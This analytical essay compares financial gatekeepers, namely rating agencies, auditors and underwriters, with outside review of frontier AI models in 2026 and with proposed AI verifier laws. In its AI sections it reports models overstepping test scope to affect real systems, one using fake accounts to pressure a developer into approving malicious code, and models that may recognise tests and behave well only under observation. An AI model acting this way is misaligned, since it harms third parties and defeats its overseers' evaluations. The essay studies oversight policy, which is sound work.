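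### What Dodd-Frank changed

| Defect before 2010 | Provision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Investors could rarely sue rating agencies successfully | An easier test for starting a fraud suit, and an end to the agencies' exemption from liability as experts | The easier test made little difference, and SEC staff suspended much of the effect of the other change |
| Federal rules forced investors to use ratings | Federal agencies had to remove ratings from their rules | Most did, but state insurance regulators and many private contracts still use them |
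| The SEC supervised the agencies loosely | A new SEC office examines each registered agency every year | The examinations continue, but the SEC still may not regulate rating methods |
| Investors never saw what reviewers such as Clayton had found | Issuers must publish outside reviewers' findings on the loans | The rule took effect in 2015 |
| Issuers chose and paid the agencies | The SEC had to study a system for assigning them | Issuers still choose and pay |

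The easier test lets a suit go forward if the investor can point to facts strongly suggesting that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the information its own method relied on. This test fits the mortgage ratings well, since the agencies had accepted the loan data without checking it. Langenbucher notes that the test had limited use in practice.

### The Ford Credit letter

The other change in liability looked more powerful. In July 2010, Dodd-Frank ended the SEC's 1982 exemption of credit ratings from expert liability, which auditors had carried since 1933. Under this rule, an expert who lets a company quote its opinion in a prospectus, the document that offers securities to the public, is liable if the opinion is misleading, unless the expert proves that it investigated properly and had good reason to believe what it said.

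The rating agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings in prospectuses. This hardly mattered for ordinary company bonds, because issuers could leave the rating out and investors could look it up elsewhere. But for bonds backed by loans, SEC rules required the prospectus to disclose any rating that the sale depended on. Issuers could not do this without the agency's consent, so the public market for these bonds stopped.

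Ford Credit, the carmaker's lending arm, needed that market to fund car loans. On July 22, 2010, the SEC's staff sent it a no-action letter, a written assurance that they would not recommend enforcement if the company left the ratings out of its prospectus. Other issuers could rely on the letter too. It was due to expire after six months, but in November the staff extended it indefinitely. The agencies kept rating the bonds and investors kept using the ratings, but the new liability did not apply because no prospectus contained them.

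The agencies had used their power as gatekeepers to block deals, but only to avoid liability for their own work. The SEC could have held out until one of them accepted the risk, perhaps for a higher fee. But the economy was still weak, and a long halt would have made it harder for people to borrow.

### Ratings after 2010

*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared ratings of American corporate bonds before and after the law. It found that ratings fell and that agencies gave more false warnings, rating more companies below investment grade that did not default within a year. Bond prices also reacted less to a downgrade, which suggests investors learned less from it.

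Lower ratings are not necessarily more accurate. Suppose an agency rates 200 companies below investment grade and 20 of them (10%) default. If the agency also moves 40 sound companies into that group to protect itself, the default rate falls to 20 out of 240, or about 8%. Investors then learn less from a low rating, even though the agency looks stricter.

Dimitrov and colleagues think the agencies were protecting their reputations. An agency suspected of rating its clients too generously can show its independence by rating harshly, even when its own analysis supports a better rating. If so, the effect should be strongest where Moody's and Standard & Poor's had the most reputation to protect. Becker and Milbourn's work suggests this was in industries where Fitch had a small market share, and Dimitrov and colleagues found the larger effects there.

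This comparison between industries makes the study better than a simple before-and-after test, but it cannot isolate the law's effect. The law applied to all the agencies at once, just after the worst embarrassment in their history, which gave them reason to grade harshly in 2011 even if Congress had done nothing. Dimitrov and colleagues adjusted for the business cycle and for companies' finances, but they had no way to adjust for that embarrassment. They also studied corporate bonds, whose ratings had held up fairly well, not the mortgage securities that had prompted the reform.

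*The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (DeHaan, 2017), a later study, reached the opposite conclusion about accuracy. It found that corporate ratings performed better after the crisis than before it, although investors seemed to rely on them less. The two studies define their periods and measure quality differently, so they may disagree less than they appear to. Together, they leave it unclear whether Dodd-Frank made corporate ratings better or worse.

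The evidence for inspecting auditors is considerably stronger than the evidence for holding rating agencies liable. Studies based on countries that blocked inspections, staggered inspection dates and differences in inspectors' findings all found effects in the same direction, whereas the main study of rating agencies' liability examines a reform that SEC staff had partly disabled. This does not show that liability fails, because Congress's version was hardly tried. The inspection studies measure warnings, fees, accruals and investors' trust, not the number of frauds prevented.

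The SEC's examinations of rating agencies have been studied far less than PCAOB inspections of auditors, and they may also be a weaker tool. A PCAOB inspector can tell an auditor that it lacked the evidence for its opinion. An SEC examiner can check whether a rating agency followed its own procedures but cannot tell the agency that its method is wrong.

### The Franken proposal

Neither law stopped companies from paying the firms that audit their accounts or rate their securities. Sarbanes-Oxley moved the choice of auditor from managers to independent directors, but the directors still spend the company's money on a firm that wants to keep the company as a client. Congress came close to a bolder change for ratings in May 2010, when the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have stopped issuers from choosing who first rated their loan-backed securities. A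 new board under the SEC, with investors in the majority, would have assigned an agency to each deal, perhaps by lottery or in rotation. Issuers would still have paid for that rating and could have bought more from agencies they chose.

The proposal directly addresses ratings shopping, since an issuer could not hide the assigned rating or threaten to take the deal elsewhere. It resembles the random assignment in Gujarat but lacks the backchecks used there. The board could have considered an agency's past accuracy, but accuracy would have taken much longer to measure than in Gujarat, because a mortgage bond can take years to fail and a backcheck takes two weeks. Opponents argued that an agency with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve. They also feared that investors would treat a rating from an assigned agency as officially approved, at a time when Congress was trying to reduce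 their reliance on ratings. Assignment also would not have fixed flaws in a model that all the agencies shared.

When the House and Senate merged their bills, they turned the amendment into an order for the SEC to study an assignment system and adopt one if necessary. The SEC's staff reported in December 2012. They did not recommend adopting the system, but suggested a public discussion, which the SEC held in May 2013. The SEC has never adopted the system, and issuers still pay the largest agencies for most of their ratings.

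## How frontier AI models are reviewed in 2026

American law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited, but as of December 2026 it does not require AI companies to get outside approval before releasing a model. Outside review of frontier models therefore depends largely on what the companies allow. There are three layers, and their terms differ a lot.

| | Company review | Third-party evaluators | Government institutes |
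|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | The company | Usually the company | The government, though companies decide what to share |
| Who pays | The company | It varies, and some work is unpaid | Taxpayers |
| Access | Full | From ten days' use of a model to a desk inside the company | Models, sometimes with their safeguards off |
| Example of a stated limit | Covers three kinds of catastrophic risk, not every harm | Did not check whether the company was following its own policies | Results do not describe models with safeguards on |

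Only the company that develops a model has its training records, unreleased versions and internal logs, so the company's review is by far the most extensive. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its conclusions in risk reports. It released a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025), with an internal review by two colleagues and an outside review by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models.

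METR is the easiest third-party evaluator to study because it publishes its reviews. Others include Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. In September 2026, METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, without pay (METR, 2026). METR had remote access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks to judge whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR said it had not checked whether Anthropic was keeping to the thresholds in its own policies, and had not assessed the model's alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the aims its developers intended. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

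METR gained much more access a month later. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic had signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto METR's findings, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

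The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government and builds many of its own tests. It can publish a worrying result, but it isn't a regulator and can't stop a company from releasing a model. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the Commerce Department.

### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in mid-August, covers the company's models as of July 15. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of it, notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

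Anthropic was mainly concerned that a misaligned model could use its position inside an organization to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. It listed eight ways this could happen, from deliberately doing poor safety research to undermining decisions in a major government. The analysis centered on two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall.

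Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed to do the review before Anthropic widened METR's access, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called the result "relatively lightweight". The table simplifies the wording of Anthropic's eight claims.

| Anthropic's claim | Who produced the evidence | Who tested it | What rests on Anthropic's word |
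|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight | Anthropic | METR read the argument | The test results and what monitoring found |
| 2. Misalignment it knows about will probably do little harm | Anthropic, from cases it had found | The UK institute had found further cases, which Anthropic had not yet analyzed | That it had found the important cases |
| 3. Severe unknown misalignment across many situations is very unlikely | Anthropic, from earlier models, models it trained to misbehave, its training methods and its alignment tests | METR read the argument, and had reviewed reports on earlier models | How it trained the models and how they behaved |
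| 4. Severe unknown misalignment limited to particular situations will probably do little harm | Anthropic, from similar but weaker evidence | METR read the argument | The same, and that models lack the skill to carry out a harmful plan |
| 5. Anthropic would probably limit the harm from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | Anthropic, from monitoring its own use of the models | METR read unpublished examples and found the monitoring weaker than it had appeared | How much activity it monitors and what it catches |
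| 6. It would be somewhat likely to limit the harm from the misalignment in claim 3 | Anthropic's judgment | METR read the argument | Its ability to respond |
| 7. The eight threats cover enough | Anthropic's judgment | Any reader can look for missing threats | Very little |
| 8. The risk that somebody deliberately corrupts a model is low | Anthropic's judgment of the difficulty and the motive | METR read the argument | The strength of its internal controls |

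The first claim supports several of the others. Failing to find severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none only if models can't evade oversight. If they can, claims 3 and 4 both become weaker. The eight claims are therefore not independent, and several could fail together, as the BBB tranches inside a CDO could.

Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low. But their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

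This agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because if a model is safe mainly for lack of capability, its successor may not be safe. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, argues that capability is becoming harder to measure too. METR's confidence in July's models therefore rests on their limited capability, which is the part of the argument likely to weaken soonest.

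Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed only minor wording and some of its methodology in response to the company's comments. The right to veto still makes it harder to interpret the published reviews as a group. If Anthropic had blocked a review, outsiders might never have learned its findings, much as investors never saw the ratings that issuers decided not to buy.

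### Reviews that changed the company's report

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. Anthropic shared drafts with METR for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and both the report and the review went through several revisions before publication. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the original and revised versions of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low, but called for deeper study of whether the model could tell when it was being tested.

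METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) was more critical. Anthropic had concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. According to the review, it based this mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

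The sample size alone is a serious problem. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 people at random and all of them had answered "no", up to 17% of its staff could plausibly have answered "yes".

METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR did what a second checker should do by setting aside the company's argument and looking for other grounds. Standard & Poor's, by contrast, had started from Enron's audited accounts. The absence of public reports is weak evidence, though, because companies don't have to announce such automation.

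Anthropic planned to revise its report, and METR wrote a second review that accounted for the expected changes. A reviewer that suggests improvements and then approves the improved version is partly judging its own advice, as Andersen did at Enron. METR addressed this by publishing both reviews and recommending the original review, so readers can see what Anthropic had first considered good enough.

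In November, METR returned to the subject with much better access in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models of July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which was AI doubling the pace of the company's research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said in the public version of its August report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

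Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate but left out most of the uncertainty. Only a reviewer who had seen both versions could point that out.

METR no longer had to rely on a written report from Anthropic, but readers still can't check most of what METR saw and have to rely on its judgment. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

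Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can judge the evaluators. An evaluator that publishes only a verdict could be careless or too friendly to the company without anyone noticing. Cotra also thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" AI companies' safety claims, because most of the claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. Auditors can check a company's profit against accounting rules, but nobody has agreed on comparable rules for calling a model's risk "low".

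### Four companies under one method

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI could start running without the company's permission. The four companies let METR test internal models, read the reasoning that the models write out before answering, and see non-public evidence about how the companies control their agents. METR considered whether the agents had the means to cause harm, a motive to try and an opportunity to succeed.

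The evidence in METR's June 2026 progress report included eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure, and public information on how AI performs in practice. METR also plotted known incidents by how far the agent had exceeded its instructions and how deceptive it had been.

Each company received a private report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR published, but they had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR therefore had more freedom than it would in September, when Anthropic could edit its summary on Opus 5.5. Results from one evaluator are also easier to compare than four separate company reports, although any mistake in METR's method would affect all four companies' results.

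URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-written summary, describes two further limits. The companies themselves confirmed which models were their most capable, and a company could withdraw without METR announcing it. If that is right, METR relied on the companies to know whether it was reviewing their most capable models, and a company that expected an embarrassing result could have withdrawn quietly.

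### The British institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute produced its own evidence by testing whether AI models could break into a company's network. In April 2026, a model completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time. The institute then built harder simulations in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

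GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts to hack a network. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, there was no security team to notice the attack, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start.

Repeating a test doesn't correct that kind of error. If all 12 runs had the same head start, 12 successes are no better than one at showing whether the model could have succeeded without it. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more reliable, provided that Sol had the same head start and still failed. A second team that rebuilt the test from scratch, much like a backcheck in Gujarat, would probably have avoided the error.

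The AI Security Institute thinks the result supports OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk. A public body therefore confirmed a company's claim by running its own test instead of reading the company's evidence. However, OpenAI had rated its models as dangerous, and a company has less reason to exaggerate danger than safety. The test also did not cover whether the safeguards on the public versions work.

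An earlier test by the institute went more seriously wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did then. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organizations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

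The institute published its findings on August 4. Anthropic released its risk report about ten days later without having examined the records of those runs, although Mythos 5 was one of the two models at the center of its argument. Anthropic acknowledged this in the report. It published its analysis on October 23, alongside a separate one by the institute. A rule requiring Anthropic to address every known outside finding before publishing its conclusion would have delayed the report but also made claim 2 more convincing.

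### Blind spots that all the layers share

XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Better training could explain the improvement, but so could evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes a test and behaves differently because of it. Test results would be the same under either explanation, but behavior outside the test would be very different.

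Unannounced checks, like the backchecks in Gujarat, help less with a model that can recognize a test from the task itself. The company, METR and a government institute might all test such a model carefully and see its best behavior.

Suppose there is a 5% chance a model has a serious hidden flaw, and each of three reviewers misses 10% of such flaws. If their misses are independent, one clean review lowers the chance of a flaw to about 0.5%, and three lower it to about 1 in 19,000. Now suppose half of flawed models recognize every test and behave well throughout, while each reviewer still independently misses 10% of the rest. One clean review then lowers the chance only to 2.8%, and three lower it to 2.6%, so the second and third reviewers add almost nothing.

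Nobody knows how often models recognize that they are being tested. Anthropic lists this evaluation awareness as a limitation in its August report and says it may be more common than the company believes, but also argues that it has stress-tested its alignment assessment against the problem. METR had asked for deeper work on it five months earlier. So the reviewers know about the problem, unlike the rating agencies, which mostly did not expect house prices to fall nationally. Knowing about it helps only if they find evidence that does not depend on how a model behaves in tests.

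Reviewers may be able to use the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, which METR could read for its four-company study. This reasoning is less useful if training has directly rewarded or penalized it, because a model may then learn to write what graders favor. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August report, highlights that report's disclosure that Anthropic had exposed its models' reasoning to this kind of pressure "quite a lot". The same problem would affect every reviewer who reads that reasoning.

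Reviewers who use the same tests can also miss the same problems. According to the blogger's reading of Anthropic's August report, the company's best task-based tests of automated research are now saturated, meaning that models score too high for the results to distinguish between them. Several reviewers using a saturated test would all miss a further jump in ability. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the published alignment tests. One of METR's five tasks for Opus 5.5 was a version of a popular public competition in training a small language model. Public tasks make results easier to compare and repeat, but a model's training data may include solutions to them.

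Sharing a test builder creates a similar risk. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems, all during tests built by the same partner. The partner's instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Engineers would call this a common-cause failure because one faulty setup undermined several separate tests.

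The search for those incidents also shows how much reviewers now depend on AI. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 test records, and reported three incidents on July 30. In August, while assembling material for METR, Anthropic noticed a set of records that the search had missed, and found the fourth incident there. It then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million that showed them. Anthropic found no further incidents as serious as the first four.

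No human team could have read 9.2 million records, so the realistic alternative to using Claude was a smaller search. But Claude was looking for misconduct by Claude models and might overlook the same things they would. Anthropic's August report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. METR seems to use language models too, since Cotra mentions that METR published its methods, but not its prompts, for investigating another incident, involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. If the company and the evaluator use the same model to sort evidence, their staff may never see what it leaves out. People could get some idea of how much the AI misses by reading a random sample of the records it cleared.

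### Which conditions from finance apply

The documents show that evaluators rely on company information. METR's October review used only Anthropic's own report, and METR said so at the top of the review. Enron's investors, by contrast, learned how little the rating agencies had checked only after the company collapsed. A disclosure like METR's protects people only if they read it. At Grenfell Tower, others treated the fire engineer's opinion as final even though it included the word "provisional", and the headline "METR agrees that the risk is low" could mislead people in the same way.

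None of these documents shows free-riding, in which a reviewer does less because another is also checking. In one case, preparing records for METR instead led Anthropic to find an incident it had missed. But free-riding would be hard to see from outside. A company might run fewer tests on a model it expects a government institute to examine, and nobody could tell without comparing its effort on models the institute did and did not test.

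The conflict of interest differs from the one in finance. METR was not paid for its September test, so it had no fee to lose. But it can't do this work without access, which the company grants and can withdraw. Because only a handful of companies build frontier models, METR is in much the same position as an audit firm with very few clients. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Employee-like access makes operational independence harder to maintain, because the evaluators work in the company's offices with its tools.

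*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest.

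The criticism of METR's authority is hard to answer, but METR's record counts against the charge that it is too friendly. It has publicly called Anthropic's arguments inadequate twice and has said that the company may have crossed its own warning threshold, whereas Andersen kept its doubts about Enron in internal memos and e-mails. Still, METR agreed in all four of the 2026 reviews described here that the risk was low or very low. It has not yet had to tell Anthropic publicly that a model is too dangerous, which is when losing access would matter most.

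METR is also a weaker gatekeeper than an auditor, because it can embarrass Anthropic but can't stop it from releasing a model. Evaluators therefore avoid the problem that Partnoy saw in legally required credit ratings. Bills now before Congress would give outside testing more legal force and could create the same problem.

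## Rules that assign responsibility among reviewers

American securities law has long had rules on when one gatekeeper may rely on another. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over false statements in a registration statement, the document a company files before it sells securities to the public. The underwriters, the investment banks that sell the securities, are liable along with the company unless they can prove a defense.

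The underwriter's defense depends on who vouched for the false statement. If an expert such as the auditor of the annual accounts vouched for it, the underwriter has to show only that it believed the statement and had no reasonable ground to doubt it. For any other statement, the underwriter must also show that it made a reasonable investigation. The standard of reasonableness is that of a prudent person managing their own property.

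### WorldCom and the limits of reliance

WorldCom sold bonds through a group of banks in May 2000 and again in May 2001. Its largest expense was line costs, the price of using other companies' networks. In April 2001 its staff recorded $771 million of these costs as an asset, which made the company look more profitable. Later corrections changed its net worth from about $50 billion to roughly minus $20 billion. When investors sued, the banks argued that they had been entitled to trust Arthur Andersen's audits, and that WorldCom's managers had deceived everyone, including Andersen.

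In *In Re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2004), Judge Denise Cote refused to accept the underwriters' defense that they had relied on audited figures without a trial. An underwriter may rely on such figures unless there are "red flags", meaning information that would make a prudent person doubt them. WorldCom had reported spending a much smaller share of its revenue on line costs than its two closest competitors, AT&T and Sprint. Cote held that a jury could treat that gap as a red flag.

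The banks replied that the gap was public and that nobody else had taken it as a sign of fraud. Cote rejected this free-rider's argument because the banks had a duty to apply their own expertise. But she did not treat every worrying fact as a red flag. The banks knew that WorldCom's chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had borrowed heavily against his shares and so had a motive to inflate their price. Cote ruled that this did not oblige the banks to question the accounts, because they had no reason to think he was dishonest.

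For the first quarter of each year, the banks had only "comfort letters" from Andersen, which described a limited review rather than an audit. Cote held that the letters were important evidence but could not establish the defense on their own. She drew on *BarChris*, a 1968 case in which the judge reasoned that if underwriters could take managers' word, making underwriters liable would give investors "no additional protection".

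A bank has a defense if it investigates properly, even if it misses the fraud. Without an investigation, it has no defense for the unaudited figures, even if investigating would have found nothing.

Underwriters do not have to repeat the audit. In an earlier case that Cote discusses, underwriters of the software company Toolworks found a memo about a backdated contract. They demanded an explanation from the auditor, got written confirmation of particular contracts and checked the accounting method with other firms. The court decided that these steps were enough.

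Some disagree that underwriters should carry this burden. Justice Lewis Powell argued in 1981 that accountants should answer for their own failures, not the people who relied on them in good faith. Underwriters may also have little time to investigate, because large companies can register securities in advance and then choose a bank within hours. A bank that insists on a long investigation may lose the business. The SEC responded that no underwriter has to go ahead before it has finished checking.

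Seventeen WorldCom underwriters agreed to pay more than $6 billion, according to *Breaking the Banks* (Longstreth, 2005), so no jury decided whether their investigation had been adequate. The ruling made careless reliance look very expensive, but it did not establish how much checking would have been enough, and it is not evidence that underwriters have caught more frauds since.

### Lead auditors and divided responsibility

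When another firm audits a company's subsidiary, the lead auditor can either supervise that firm and take responsibility for the whole opinion or divide responsibility with it under the PCAOB's *AS 1206*. If it divides responsibility, its report must name the other firm and disclose how much of the company that firm audited. If a group has $10 billion of assets and another firm audited a subsidiary with $3 billion, the lead auditor might state in its report that it did not audit 30% of the assets and relies solely on the other firm for that part.

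The lead auditor must still check how the parts fit together, including transactions between subsidiaries. This addresses Tuch's worry about frauds that nobody can see from one part of a company alone. The lead auditor must also establish that the other firm knows the relevant rules, and get written confirmation that it is independent and licensed. If the lead auditor can't divide responsibility, perhaps because it doubts the other firm's competence, it must do the necessary work itself, qualify or withhold its opinion, or withdraw.

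The new standard applies to financial years ending on or after December 15, 2024. The Center for Audit Quality's *CAQ Alert 2024-01* (2024) explains that the wider set of changes was meant to involve lead auditors more closely in other firms' work. The SEC approved these changes in its *Order Granting Approval of Amendments to Auditing Standards* (2022). The international standard, ISA 600 (Revised), is stricter because the group auditor is responsible for the whole opinion and normally may not mention the other firm in its report.

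The stricter rule gives investors one firm to hold responsible, while the American option gives them more information about who did the work. Neither allows a lead auditor to rely on another firm's work without taking responsibility for it or disclosing the reliance.

### What AI laws require

AI laws divide responsibility less precisely. State and international rules have been converging on requiring companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but it does not require an outside audit.

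The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, sets out when a company must get an independent assessment, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. The article also warns that many assessors are small and could easily come to depend on money from the companies they assess.

In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which, unlike the California and New York laws, requires independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Connecticut enacted a pilot in which the state may approve up to five private verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not fully protect it from liability.

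By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of the three main federal proposals: the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

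Federal law could also limit what states may do. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would stop states from passing new laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the June draft that preceded it included a three-year ban on certain state AI laws. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft combined federal power to block models with an override of state law.

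### Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, contains detailed rules for private reviewers. LegiScan lists that version as pending in a House committee. Trahan has since revised the bill, so the provisions described here may change.

The July text provides for two outside reviews. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must hire an auditor every year to check whether the developer follows its own safety framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough. The annual audit resembles Clayton's mortgage reviews before 2008, which tested only whether lenders followed their own rules.

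The verifier must report at least every six months and must send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could redact the public version but could not keep a bad report from the government. The report must describe any limits on what the verifier could examine, and a senior person must certify that it omits nothing material. If the verifier hires a subcontractor, it remains fully responsible for the result, whereas an American lead auditor can divide responsibility.

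If a verifier learns that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to report the change. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Only the Secretary can then suspend the model, including its use inside the company. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

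A careless verifier faces much weaker penalties than a careless underwriter. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. The main threat is losing the license. The regulator must revoke it if models the verifier approved turn out to have inadequate protection, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

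A regulator may hesitate to revoke a verifier's license when there are few others to take over the work. If five companies need verifiers and only two exist, revoking one license leaves one firm to review all five. PwC's rivals were in a similar position when Japan's regulator suspended ChuoAoyama, PwC's affiliate there, and many clients later returned to ChuoAoyama.

The bill partly addresses bad reviews by letting the regulator order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which could work like the backchecks in Gujarat. But the bill does not require these assessments to be random or unannounced, and it does not prevent the original verifier from doing them. They also need a capable regulator, and *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes the bill for doing little to set up the office that would oversee the verifiers.

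Some in the industry think the regime is already too demanding. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft.

### Private verifiers, public assessors or insurers

The idea of licensed private regulators comes largely from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets*, they propose a system in which the government sets the goals and private firms compete to find the best way to reach them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that such firms would attract excellent staff and build track records.

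Track records would be slow to separate good verifiers from bad ones, because catastrophes should be rare. Suppose each client of a careful verifier has a 1% chance of a catastrophe per year, and each client of a careless one has a 2% chance. After five years with two clients each, the careful verifier has a 90% chance of a clean record and the careless one an 82% chance. Smaller incidents would provide more evidence, if companies report them.

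AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates the danger loses its own money, so it has a reason to investigate properly and charge reckless companies more.

However, having capital at risk did not make AIG, Ambac and MBIA careful before 2008. All three insured mortgage securities even though they stood to lose heavily if the securities failed. A limit on the payout also weakens an insurer's incentive to insist on safeguards. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It saves society $100 million on average, so it is worth buying. But if the policy pays at most $1 billion, the safeguard saves the insurer only $1 million on average.

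CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* adds that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed good ways to verify customers' security. A post from the Institute for Law & AI, whose author works for an AI insurance start-up, leaves open whether insurance would reduce harm or turn verification into box-ticking. Insurers would therefore need evaluators too, though an evaluator chosen by the insurer would have less reason to please the developer.

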